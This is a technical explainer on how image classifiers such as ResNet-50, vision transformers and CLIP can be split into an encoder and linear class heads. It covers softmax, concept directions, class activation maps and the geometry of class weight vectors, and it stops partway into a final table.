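# Encoders, linear class heads and concept directions in image classifiers

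## Background: features, class scores and concepts

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "vase". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which perform many simple arithmetic steps using constants, called weights, learned from labelled pictures. The network turns the picture into a list of numbers, its feature vector, and the last step computes one score per class from that list. Researchers who want to know why a network gave a particular answer often look for directions in the space of feature vectors that correspond to concepts people have words for, such as stripes, grass or wheels. This approach is appealing partly because the last step is linear in most classifiers, so anyone with its weights can calculate how moving in a given direction changes every class score. No calculation on those weights can show whether the direction matches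 the concept it is named after.

### From pixels to a feature vector

A computer stores a colour picture as an array of numbers, with three per pixel giving the strengths of red, green and blue. A picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high is stored as 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers.

A neural network processes this array in stages called layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, forms many weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum and usually passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. Each output is called an activation, and the part of the layer that produces it is a unit, or neuron. Many image networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)=\max(0,a)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted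 sums is itself a weighted sum. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, so the output of a layer is a stack of maps, or channels, each of which records how strongly one local pattern occurs at each position.

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) described ResNet-50, the standard example in this field. The network takes a 224 × 224 image crop. Its feature maps shrink and increase in number, from 56 × 56 positions with 256 channels after the first group of blocks to 7 × 7 positions with 2,048 channels after the last. The network then averages each channel over its 49 positions, which gives a vector of 2,048 numbers. None is negative, because the last ReLU sets negative values to zero before the averaging. A final layer computes 1,000 class scores from this vector, using 2,048 weights and one constant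 for each class. The layers up to the feature vector form the encoder, and the weights and constant for each class form that class's head.

The 1,000 classes come from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly competition based on it, which began in 2010 and drew more than fifty institutions. For the 2012 edition, He and colleagues trained on the 1.28 million training images and evaluated on 50,000 others. The classes are nouns from WordNet, a lexical database of English, and crowd workers supplied most of the labels. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016) gives "sea snake", "sandwich", "vase" and "leopard" as examples. "Zebra" is also a class, but "striped" is not. The training labels don't mark which pictures contain stripes, so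 if part of the feature vector tracks stripes, that is a by-product of training on the classes.

Researchers still use ResNet-50, although it is more than ten years old and far from the strongest vision model. For example, *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) tests concept directions on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

### Scores, probabilities and the loss

The scores that leave the final layer are called logits. A logit can be any real number and means little on its own. The softmax function turns a list of logits $s_1,\dots,s_K$ into probabilities:

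$$p_c=\frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{s_k}}$$

Suppose a classifier has three classes and gives a picture the logits 2 for zebra, 1 for leopard and 0 for vase. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities because the common factor $e^{10}$ cancels, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

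These outputs are probabilities in the sense that they are positive and add up to one. The formula doesn't guarantee that a class given probability 0.665 is correct about two-thirds of the time.

The cross-entropy loss measures how wrong the probabilities are as a single number. For a picture whose true class is $y$, the loss is $-\ln p_y$. For the picture above, it is 0.41 if the true class is zebra and 2.41 if it is vase. The training program averages the loss over many pictures and changes the weights of the whole network in small steps to reduce that average.

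### Directions and hyperplanes

A list of $D$ numbers is also a point in a space of $D$ dimensions, or an arrow from the origin to that point. The inner product of two such vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results, and the norm of a vector is its length:

$$a\cdot z=\sum_{i=1}^{D}a_i z_i,\qquad \lVert a\rVert=\sqrt{a\cdot a},\qquad a\cdot z=\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert z\rVert\cos\theta$$

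Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. The inner product is positive when $\theta$ is less than 90°, zero when it is exactly 90° (the vectors are then orthogonal), and negative when it is greater. Dividing the inner product by both lengths gives $\cos\theta$, the cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1. A direction is a vector whose length we ignore, and by convention we scale it to norm 1.

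The vector $a=(3,4)$ has norm 5 and direction $(0.6,\,0.8)$. The point $z=(2,1)$ has inner product 10 with $a$ and 2 with the unit direction, so the projection of $z$ onto that direction has length 2.

A hyperplane is the set of points $z$ that satisfy $a\cdot z+b=0$ for some nonzero vector $a$ and constant $b$. It is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a flat 2,047-dimensional surface in ResNet-50's 2,048-dimensional feature space. The vector $a$ is perpendicular to the hyperplane and is called its normal. The value $a\cdot z+b$ is positive on one side of the hyperplane and negative on the other. For example, with $a=(3,4)$ and $b=-5$, the point $(2,1)$ has the value 5, so it lies on the positive side, at a distance of $5/\lVert a\rVert=1$ from the hyperplane. A linear classifier with two classes computes $a\cdot z+b$ and uses its sign to choose the class. Moving $z$ parallel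 to the hyperplane doesn't change the value, and among steps of a fixed length, a step in the direction of $a$ raises it the most.

In a space of 2,048 dimensions, unlike in a two-dimensional picture, two directions picked at random are almost always close to orthogonal, with a typical cosine of around 0.02 in absolute value. The space can hold at most 2,048 exactly orthogonal directions but, as Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues note, exponentially many approximately orthogonal ones. In principle, then, a network could assign directions to far more concepts than it has units.

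### What counts as a concept

Researchers do not agree on what a concept is. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that a precise definition is not easy to give, and list desirable properties instead. Examples of a concept should be meaningful on their own, and different people should give them similar meanings. The examples should look like each other and unlike examples of other concepts. The network should also need the concept to classify an image correctly. The survey *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) finds that most work treats a concept as anything natural language can describe, such as "ear", "fluffy" or "fluffy ear", though some authors mean a meaningful region of an image.

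The requirement in that list that a concept matter to the network is awkward. An image can have stripes whether or not any classifier uses them, and a definition that requires the network to use a property makes it hard to report that a network ignores it. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, avoid this problem by defining a concept as a function that gives every possible input a number from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), with values in between for partial presence. "Contains wheels" is such a function, and whether wheels help explain the answer "vehicle" is a separate question to investigate.

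In practice, people usually supply the function by labelling pictures. For *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau and colleagues merged several labelled collections into one, Broden, which covers objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours and ties each label to an English word. One pixel can carry several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". A looser method is to collect a few dozen example pictures and let them stand for the concept. Both methods fit the ordinary meaning of "concept", a property that people can name or recognise in images.

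### The linear representation hypothesis

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a concept as a direction in feature space, so a picture with more of the concept has a feature vector further along that direction. Researchers still have to test this claim for each model, layer and concept.

The linear representation hypothesis's current popularity dates from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which Elhage and colleagues described networks as composed of features "represented as directions". They had several older findings in mind, especially a famous one about word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted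 two papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They found that many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a linear method, without testing it.

Lee and colleagues also object, with some justification, that the usual wording cannot be proved false. The strong version, that networks represent all their features as directions, is probably false, since language models represent the days of the week in a circle, for instance. But no counterexample can refute the weak version, that networks represent some features as directions, because a defender can reply that the claim did not cover that feature. Lee and colleagues propose naming the model, the place in the network, the feature and the data each time the claim is made.

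Most of their evidence comes from language models. For images, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested 46 encoders on changes such as "two" to "three". They paired each picture of two things with a similar picture of three, subtracted one feature vector from the other, and checked whether the differences pointed the same way. Within one kind of picture, such as handwritten digits or raised fingers, the differences agreed better than chance in every case. A direction taken from one kind of picture and tested on another beat chance in only 46.9% of cases, and in 18.3% for "dry" to "wet". Even agreement that beats chance can be weak. In the supervised network whose figures they display, the average cosine for "two" to "three" was 0.45 to 0.59 within a kind of picture, but across kinds it was either 0.03 to 0.05 or indistinguishable from chance.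 So a "three" direction found on digits may be real but barely match the one for fingers. Encoders trained on pictures with captions did better.

Sonthalia and colleagues distinguish this from linear separability, a weaker property which requires only that some hyperplane divides the pictures with the concept from those without it. Linear separability can hold even when no single direction leads from one group to the other.

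### The early history

The idea that directions in an image network might carry meaning is older than the term "concept direction". Around 2013, researchers usually interpreted a unit by finding the images that activated it most and looking for what they had in common. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, did the same with random directions. They looked for held-out images $x$ with the largest inner product $\langle\phi(x),v\rangle$, where $\phi(x)$ is the vector of activations and $v$ is a random vector instead of the one that picks out a single unit. On handwritten digits, and on ImageNet photographs with the network AlexNet, the top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the top images for a unit. The researchers concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole and not in individual units.

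The evidence was thin, because it consisted of a few rows of pictures judged by eye, and people are good at finding a common thread in ten images. Later work also renewed some support for the idea that single units represent concepts. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau and colleagues, 2020) compared units with labelled concepts and found many that matched one, including units for "tree" in networks that had never had "tree" as a label. Researchers still dispute whether single units are special, but by then they had begun to study arbitrary directions as well.

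In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) froze a trained network and trained a separate linear classifier, $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$, to predict an image's class from each layer's activations $h$. They called these classifiers probes and compared them to thermometers, since a probe takes a reading without changing the network. In ResNet-50, the probe's error on ImageNet was 0.99 at the input, 0.94 after the first block and 0.31 after the sixteenth and last, and it fell at almost every step in between.

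Later layers cannot contain more information about the picture than earlier ones, but the information becomes easier for a linear classifier, or probe, to use. Alain and Bengio attribute this to the cross-entropy loss, which directly trains the last layer to make the classes linearly separable; any separability in earlier layers is a by-product. They also found that the random early layers of an untrained digit-classification network cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is available, but not that training put it there or that the network uses it.

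A probe need not predict the network's own classes. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained a probe to distinguish pictures of a human concept, such as "striped", from random pictures. They took the normal to the resulting hyperplane as the concept's direction, called a concept activation vector, and measured how the zebra logit changes with a small step along it. A user could define a new concept with as few as 30 pictures from a search engine, without access to the training data.

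The number that measures how much stripes matter for zebra rests on two claims, that the step changes the zebra score and that the step amounts to adding stripes. The first can be true without the second. A randomly chosen set of pictures also yields a vector that has some effect on the score, so Kim and colleagues added a statistical test to weed out such cases. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point to a harder case, in which the probe picks up something that merely tends to accompany the concept and still classifies well. Lee and colleagues draw a related distinction between the formation of a representation (whether the concept can be read off the features) and its use (whether the rest of the network relies on it for the output). For any proposed concept direction, then, how it affects the class scores and whether it represents the concept it is labeled with are separate questions.

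## Cutting a classifier into an encoder and class heads

Both questions presuppose a feature space in which to look for directions, and choosing one amounts to cutting the network in two. The part before the cut is the encoder $h$, which turns an image $x$ into a feature vector $h(x)$. The part after it contains one head per class, $g_c$, which turns that vector into the score of class $c$:

$$f_c(x)=g_c(h(x)),\qquad c=1,\dots,K$$

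Stacking the $K$ heads into a single function $g$ gives the shorter form $f=g\circ h$, which means applying $h$ first and then $g$. All classes share the same $h(x)$. The heads need not be linear. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024), for example, the encoder and the head are each a stack of linear and non-linear layers.

### Where a cut is possible

A network that is a plain chain of layers can be cut after any layer. In general, the output at the cut, $h(x)$, must contain everything the later layers use. Two images with the same $h(x)$ must always get the same scores, because otherwise no function of $h(x)$ could produce those scores.

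Skip connections can break this condition. In the residual networks of He and colleagues, a block takes an input $z$ and computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(F(z)+z)$, where $F$ is a short stack of layers and the skip connection carries $z$ around them unchanged. Suppose we cut inside $F$, just after a layer that computes $u=\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1-z_2)$. The inputs $(3,1)$ and $(5,3)$ both give $u=2$, but the block later adds $z$ back, so its outputs and the class scores can differ even though $u$ is the same. We could include $z$ in the feature vector along with $u$, but it is simpler to cut after the addition.

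ResNet-50 has 16 such blocks, in groups of 3, 4, 6 and 3, and a cut after any block is safe. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet*, a widely used implementation, runs the opening layers, the four groups, the average pooling and the final linear layer in sequence. A cut between any two of these steps is also safe, because each step takes only the output of the step before and every skip connection begins and ends inside a group.

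Any layered network can be cut into an encoder and a head, even if it represents no concept as a direction. The split therefore does not depend on the linear representation hypothesis, although Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) present it as part of that hypothesis in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*.

### Notation, and the word "decoder"

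The same letter can stand for the encoder in one paper and the class head in another. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, write $f=g\circ h$, where $h$ is the encoder. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, write $f(x)=h(g(x))$, where $g$ is the encoder.

| Work | Encoder | Head | Output of the head |
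|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | $f_l$ | $h_{l,k}$ | logit of class $k$ |
| Fel and colleagues | $h$ | $g$ | one output per class |
| Bhusal and colleagues | $g$ | $h$ | all the logits |
| Canizales and colleagues | $M^{enc}$ | $M^{head}$ | the predicted class |

The last column matters more than the notation. A logit changes smoothly as the feature vector moves, so Kim and colleagues can take its derivative along a concept direction. Canizales and colleagues instead erase concepts from the feature vector and check whether the predicted class changes, because it is constant within a region and changes only at the boundary. From here on, $h$ is the encoder, as in Fel and colleagues, and $g_c$ is the head that returns the logit of class $c$.

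Some writers call the head a decoder, which can be confused with the decoder in an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then uses its decoder to rebuild it. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes a classifier that also has a decoder of this kind, which reconstructs the picture from concept vectors, each multiplied by the predicted presence of its concept. *ConSim* (2025) uses "concept decoder" for a function between $h$ and $g$ that turns amounts of concepts back into a feature vector. A class head reduces the feature vector to one number, from 2,048 in ResNet-50, and doesn't rebuild the picture or the features.

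### An image on its way through ResNet-50

The layer sizes that He and colleagues list give the length of the feature vector at each of the natural cuts in ResNet-50:

| Cut after | Shape of the output | Numbers per image | Left in the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| first group | 56 × 56 × 256 | 802,816 | 13 blocks, averaging, linear layer |
| second group | 28 × 28 × 512 | 401,408 | 9 blocks, averaging, linear layer |
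| third group | 14 × 14 × 1,024 | 200,704 | 3 blocks, averaging, linear layer |
| fourth group | 7 × 7 × 2,048 | 100,352 | averaging, linear layer |
| average pooling | 2,048 | 2,048 | linear layer |

Before the pooling, the output is a stack of maps. Kim and colleagues flatten it into one vector by writing all the entries in a single row. The picture itself is a list of 150,528 numbers. The vector after the first group is more than five times as long as that list, and the one after pooling is about 73 times shorter than it.

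At the last cut, the zebra head consists of 2,048 weights and a constant, or 2,049 parameters. The thousand heads together have 2,049,000 of the 25,557,032 parameters that PyTorch lists for the whole network, so the encoder holds about 92% of them and each head holds about one in 12,500. Deleting the other 999 heads would leave the zebra logit unchanged but would change the zebra probability, because the softmax uses all the logits.

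The head is linear here because only linear operations follow the cut. Cutting at the end of the convolutional layers does not always give a linear head. VGG-19, an older network that He and colleagues use for comparison, has three fully connected layers after its convolutions, with 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 outputs. A cut right after the convolutions leaves all three layers in the head, with ReLUs between them. To get linear heads from VGG-19, we have to cut after the second layer of 4,096.

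In ResNet-50, by contrast, the last two cuts in the table both leave linear heads, because an average is a weighted sum. Each class score is a linear function of the 100,352 numbers before pooling, with each channel's weight divided by 49 and repeated at all 49 positions.

### Why averaging and a linear head can change places

Let $a(p)$ be the vector of channel values at position $p$ of the last feature map, and let $N$ be the number of positions, 49 in ResNet-50. Average pooling gives $h(x)=\frac1N\sum_p a(p)$. A linear head with weight vector $w_c$ and constant $b_c$ then computes

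$$w_c\cdot\Big(\frac1N\sum_{p}a(p)\Big)+b_c=\frac1N\sum_{p}w_c\cdot a(p)+b_c=\frac1N\sum_{p}\big(w_c\cdot a(p)+b_c\big)$$

The first step holds because the inner product of $w_c$ with a sum is the sum of the inner products, and the second because the average of $N$ copies of $b_c$ is $b_c$. So we get the same class score whether we average first and apply the head once, or apply the head at every position and average the results. The class score is therefore the average of $N$ local scores, $M_c(p)=w_c\cdot a(p)+b_c$.

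Suppose a feature map has 2 × 2 positions and two channels, with the values

$$a_1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad a_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The channel averages are 1.5 and 1. If the zebra head has the weights $(2,-1)$ and no constant, the zebra score is $2\times1.5-1=2$. If the vase head has the weights $(-1,3)$, the vase score is $-1.5+3=1.5$. Applying the same heads at each position gives

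$$M_{\text{zebra}}=\begin{pmatrix}8&-1\\3&-2\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_{\text{vase}}=\begin{pmatrix}-4&3\\1&6\end{pmatrix}$$

These grids average to 2 and 1.5, the logits for zebra and vase. The top left corner supplies nearly all of the support for zebra, while the bottom right supports vase. Since probabilities depend only on differences between logits, the difference of the two grids is often more informative than either alone. It is 12 and −4 in the top row and 2 and −8 in the bottom row, and averages 0.5, which is zebra's lead over vase.

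The exchange fails for max pooling, which keeps the largest value of each channel. The maxima here are 4 and 2, so the zebra score would be $2\times4-2=6$, but the largest local zebra score is 8.

### Class activation maps

A grid of local scores like $M_{\text{zebra}}$ is called a class activation map. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced the technique in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* to show which regions of a picture count towards a class. They enlarge the grid to the size of the picture and overlay it. Their formula uses a sum instead of the average and sets the constant to zero, because they found that the constant hardly affected classification. *Staging Epileptogenesis with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) includes the factor $1/N$, as ResNet-50 does, which changes only the scale of the map.

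Many networks of the time did not end in average pooling and one linear layer, so Zhou and colleagues rebuilt them. They replaced the fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGGnet with a convolutional layer of 1,024 units, average pooling and a linear layer, then trained the result further on ImageNet. They changed GoogLeNet similarly. The networks lost some accuracy, with VGGnet's error rising from 31.2% to 33.4% and AlexNet's from 42.6% to 51.1%. Adding two more convolutional layers to AlexNet lowered its error to 44.9%.

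To test the maps, they drew a box around the largest connected area where the map exceeded 20% of its maximum, and compared it with a box drawn by a person. An answer counted as correct if one of the network's top five classes came with a good box. With a slightly more elaborate method of choosing boxes, the altered GoogLeNet had an error of 37.1% on the test images, compared with 34.2% for AlexNet trained on human-drawn boxes. The altered GoogLeNet was trained without any boxes, so this is good evidence that the local scores track where objects are.

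A GoogLeNet with max pooling classified about as well as one with average pooling (35.6% against 35.0% error) but located objects slightly worse, with a top-five error of 45.3% against 43.0% on the validation images. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the fact that responding to more of an object's distinctive parts raises the average, while the maximum depends only on the strongest response.

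A class activation map locates the support for a class only roughly, because each position in the last feature map depends on a large region of the picture, often well beyond the square it covers when the map is enlarged. The map also doesn't show which property is responsible. If the zebra map is bright over an animal's flank, the cause may be the stripes, the outline of the body or something else in the same place.

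Methods that look for concepts also cut the network either before or after pooling. Fel and colleagues compare two methods that break feature vectors down into a small set of directions. ICE works on the feature maps before pooling, so its concepts have a location in the picture, while CRAFT's concepts have none because it works on the pooled vectors.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer has no convolutional feature map to average. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut the picture into square patches and turn each patch into a vector, so a 224 × 224 pixel picture with 16 × 16 pixel patches gives 196 vectors. They add one more vector, the class token, which starts from the same learned values for every picture. A series of blocks then updates all 197 vectors. Each block has an attention step that replaces every vector with a mixture of information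 from all of them, using weights that depend on the picture. After the last block and a final rescaling, the class token is the feature vector, with 768 entries in ViT-Base, the smallest of their models.

If the cut comes after the last block, the head uses only the class token, so the encoder can discard the 196 patch vectors. A valid cut one block earlier has to keep all 197 × 768 = 151,296 numbers, because the last attention step still mixes the patch vectors into the class token.

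Whether the heads are linear depends on the stage of training. Dosovitskiy and colleagues first train the model on a very large collection of images, using a non-linear head with a hidden layer. They then replace that head with a single linear layer whose weights start at zero, and continue training on the final task. Studying directions in such a model therefore requires knowing whether it is the version from before or after the replacement.

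The class token is not an average of the patch vectors, so its class score is not the average of the scores the head would give each patch vector. Multiplying $w_c$ by each patch vector therefore does not split the class score into local parts.

### CLIP, where captions supply the heads

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which has no fixed list of classes. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that produce vectors in the same space. Training used batches of 32,768 pictures with their captions. It raised the cosine similarity between each picture and its own caption, and lowered the similarity between that picture and the other captions in the batch.

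To classify pictures, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "A photo of a zebra." The text encoder turns it into a vector $t_c$, scaled to length 1. If $z$ is the image vector and $\alpha$ a positive constant fixed in training, the score is

$$s_c=\alpha\,t_c\cdot\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}$$

This is a linear head with weight vector $\alpha t_c$ and no constant if the cut comes after the division by $\lVert z\rVert$, which makes the division part of the encoder, as in *Interpreting CLIP* (2023). If the cut comes before the division, the head is not linear, because doubling $z$ leaves every CLIP score unchanged, whereas it would double the output of a linear head with no constant.

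The user can compute the text vectors once and reuse them for every picture. No one has to train the heads on labelled examples. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as the original ResNet-50, without using any of ImageNet's labelled training pictures.

The wording of the caption sets the weights. "Crane" on its own is ambiguous, and ImageNet has one class for the machine and another for the bird. Putting class names into the template "A photo of a …" raised accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging the text vectors of 80 templates for each class added another 3.5 points. As with average pooling, the inner product of a picture's vector with the average of the 80 text vectors is the average of its inner products with each of them. Rescaling the averaged vector to length 1 multiplies that class's scores by a constant.

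As the crane example suggests, a weight vector made from the word "zebra" does not necessarily stand for the concept of a zebra. The caption gives the vector a name, but which pictures score highly depends on what the two encoders learned from their training data.

*Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023) describes the reverse experiment. The researchers used a linear map to move the class weight vectors of three ordinary ImageNet classifiers, including a ResNet-50, into CLIP's space, then generated text from each vector. They had to adjust the weight vectors first because the map had been fitted to the feature vectors of images. A weight vector has the same number of entries as a feature vector but need not resemble the features of any image.

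One version of CLIP uses a modified ResNet-50 as its image encoder. It replaces average pooling with an attention step, so it too lacks the plain average that class activation maps rely on.

### Cutting earlier

Cutting before the penultimate layer may suit some concepts better. Bhusal and colleagues, who cut at the penultimate layer, note that earlier layers tend to respond to edges and textures and deeper ones to parts of objects. Someone interested in stripes might well prefer an earlier layer, and Kim and colleagues designed their method to work at any layer. Most methods that extract concepts automatically use a deep layer. Fel and colleagues note that earlier work gave no quantitative or theoretical grounds for this choice, though their own measurements on ResNet-50 favour the last block.

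Cutting the network at an earlier layer makes the heads non-linear. With a linear head, adding a vector $v$ to the features changes the score of class $c$ by $w_c\cdot v$ for every picture. With the non-linear head $g(z)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1-z_2)$, the change depends on the picture's features. At $z=(3,1)$, raising $z_1$ by 1 raises the score by 2, but at $z=(0,3)$ the same step has no effect because $z_1-z_2$ stays negative. Any single number for a direction's effect on a whole class therefore has to summarise many different effects.

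With an earlier cut, the heads also share parameters. If we cut ResNet-50 after the third group, the zebra head contains the last three blocks, the pooling and the zebra weights. By the layer sizes above, it has about 15 million parameters, of which only 2,049 are specific to zebra. The leopard head has its own 2,049 and shares the rest. The two heads are still different functions of the feature vector, but retraining the shared blocks for one class would change the other 999 heads as well.

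Designers sometimes choose a non-linear head. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) describes a network that computes a separate vector for each concept, whose length between 0 and 1 indicates how far the concept is present. The head is an attention layer that, like a linear head, has one learned vector for each output, here called a query. But the query weights each concept relative to the other concepts in the same picture, so strengthening one concept can change how much the others count.

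## Linear class heads as directions in feature space

When the network is split just before its final linear layer, the logit of class $c$ is $s_c=w_c\cdot h(x)+b_c$, where $b_c$ is a constant bias. Since $w_c$ has one entry for each feature, it is a vector in feature space. The geometry of these vectors determines which changes in the features can alter the classifier's answer.

Take a classifier with three features, three classes and zero biases:

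$$w_{\text{zebra}}=(2,1,0),\qquad w_{\text{horse}}=(-1,2,0),\qquad w_{\text{tiger}}=(2,-1,0)$$

Suppose the first feature stands for stripes and the second for a horse-like body, and that features can be negative, unlike those of ResNet-50. A picture with the features $(1.5,\,1,\,4)$ gets these logits:

$$s_{\text{zebra}}=3+1+0=4,\qquad s_{\text{horse}}=-1.5+2+0=0.5,\qquad s_{\text{tiger}}=3-1+0=2$$

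The softmax turns them into probabilities of about 0.86, 0.03 and 0.12.

### Length, angle and bias

Writing the inner product in terms of lengths and the angle $\theta_c$ between $w_c$ and $h(x)$ gives

$$s_c=\lVert w_c\rVert\,\lVert h(x)\rVert\cos\theta_c+b_c$$

The length of the feature vector is the same for every class. With zero biases, doubling the features doubles every logit, which keeps the ranking but makes the probabilities more extreme, so the probability of zebra rises from 0.86 to 0.98. The bias $b_c$ adds the same amount to the logit of class $c$ for every picture. Raising it by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, doubles the odds of class $c$ against each other class.

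In principle, a class could be predicted often because it has a long weight vector or a large bias. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) found small biases and weight vectors of similar length in the final layers of several trained networks, so the prediction depends mostly on the angle between the feature vector and each class's weight vector. The cosine between the weight vectors of two classes was typically close to $-1/(K-1)$ for $K$ classes, or about −0.001 for the thousand classes of ImageNet. Related classes, such as breeds of dog, had weakly positive cosines. To remove the effects of length and bias, some designers use a cosine head, which rescales every weight vector to the same length and, as *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) notes, usually has no bias.

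The angle can still be misleading. All three weight vectors in the example have length $\sqrt5$, and the feature vector makes an angle of 66° with zebra's weight vector, which looks like a poor match. If we set the third feature to 0 instead of 4, the angle falls to 7°, but every logit stays the same because the cosine grows by the same factor as the feature vector's length shrinks. In a head like CLIP's, which divides the features by their length, a large third feature would shrink all the cosines and bring the scores closer together.

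### The boundary between two classes

The ratio of two softmax probabilities has no denominator left in it, so its logarithm is just a difference of logits:

$$\ln\frac{p_c}{p_k}=s_c-s_k=(w_c-w_k)\cdot h(x)+(b_c-b_k)$$

The two classes have equal logits on a hyperplane with normal $w_c-w_k$, and the biases only shift it. A feature vector's distance from the hyperplane is the gap between the two logits divided by $\lVert w_c-w_k\rVert$.

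For zebra and tiger the normal is $(0,2,0)$, so only the horse-like body separates them. Zebra's logit is 2 higher than tiger's, so the picture is $2/2=1$ from the boundary. For zebra and horse the normal is $(3,-1,0)$, with length 3.16, and zebra's lead of 3.5 puts the picture $3.5/3.16=1.11$ from the boundary. Zebra's lead over horse is 1.5 larger than its lead over tiger, but the boundary with horse is only 0.11 further away. Classes with similar weight vectors have a short difference vector, so a step of a given length can change the odds between them by less.

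With $K > 2$ classes, the head predicts class $c$ wherever class $c$ has the highest score. This region is the intersection of $K-1$ half-spaces, so it is convex. If two feature vectors are both classified as zebra, so is every point on the line segment between them.

*Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (2023) uses distances to decision boundaries to recognise pictures unlike the training data. It defines the distance to another class as the distance to the nearest point where that class wins. The two-class formula can underestimate this distance. For example, the features $(2,-0.5,0)$ are classified as tiger, and the hyperplane where tiger and horse tie is 1.77 away. But at the nearest point on that hyperplane, $(0.75,\,0.75,\,0)$, zebra scores higher than both. The nearest point where horse ties for the highest score is 2.06 away. An exact formula is difficult because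 a third class can lie in between. The paper instead attributes the lack of one to non-convex regions, but the regions of a linear head are always convex.

### Adding the same vector to every head

Adding the same vector $u$ to all the weight vectors adds $u\cdot h(x)$ to every logit. The common factor $e^{u\cdot h(x)}$ cancels in the softmax, so the probabilities don't change. This property is called the shift invariance of the softmax. For example, adding $(-2,0,0)$ to the three vectors above gives $(0,1,0)$ for zebra, $(-3,2,0)$ for horse and $(0,-1,0)$ for tiger. The new classifier assigns the same probabilities to every picture, but its zebra head has no weight on stripes. The shift preserves differences between weight vectors, so zebra's weight on stripes exceeds horse's by 3 and equals tiger's in both versions. The logits do change, so a number computed from a single logit depends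 on which of the equivalent versions we use.

In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) choose one version of the weights by subtracting the average weight vector from each class's weight vector. Here the average is $(1,\,\tfrac23,\,0)$, and subtracting it leaves $(1,\,\tfrac13,\,0)$ for zebra, $(-2,\,\tfrac43,\,0)$ for horse and $(1,\,-\tfrac53,\,0)$ for tiger.

Training on the cross-entropy loss doesn't favor any of the versions. For a picture with features $h$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $w_c$ is $(p_c-1)h$ if $c$ is the true class and $p_c h$ if it isn't. The probabilities sum to one, so these gradients sum to zero over the classes, and plain gradient descent leaves the average weight vector at its random starting point. Many training recipes add a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which shrinks the average towards zero.

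### The score-relevant subspace

A step $v$ in feature space changes the log-odds between $c$ and $k$ by $(w_c-w_k)\cdot v$. If $v$ is orthogonal to all of these differences, no odds change, and neither does any probability. If it isn't, at least one pair of classes shifts. What matters is therefore the set of all weighted sums of the differences, the score-relevant subspace:

$$S=\operatorname{span}\{\,w_c-w_k : c,k=1,\dots,K\,\}$$

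In the example, $(3,-1,0)$ and $(0,2,0)$ span the plane of the first two axes. The third axis is orthogonal to this plane, so raising the third feature from 4 to 400 would not change the class probabilities, even though it was already the picture's largest feature. The stripes axis is not orthogonal to $S$, so adding one unit of stripes does change them. The logits become 6, −0.5 and 4, horse drops to 0.001, and zebra and tiger rise slightly to 0.88 and 0.12. But zebra remains $e^2\approx7.4$ times as probable as tiger, because the extra unit raises both logits by 2.

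$S$ has at most $K-1$ dimensions. Subtracting the last class's weight vector from each of the others gives $K-1$ vectors, and every other difference is a linear combination of these, since $w_c-w_k=(w_c-w_K)-(w_k-w_K)$. $S$ also can't have more dimensions than the feature space. ResNet-50 has 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, so $S$ has at most 999 dimensions, and at least 1,049 dimensions cannot affect the probabilities.

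| Classifier | Features | Classes | Dimensions of $S$, at most | Dimensions without effect, at least |
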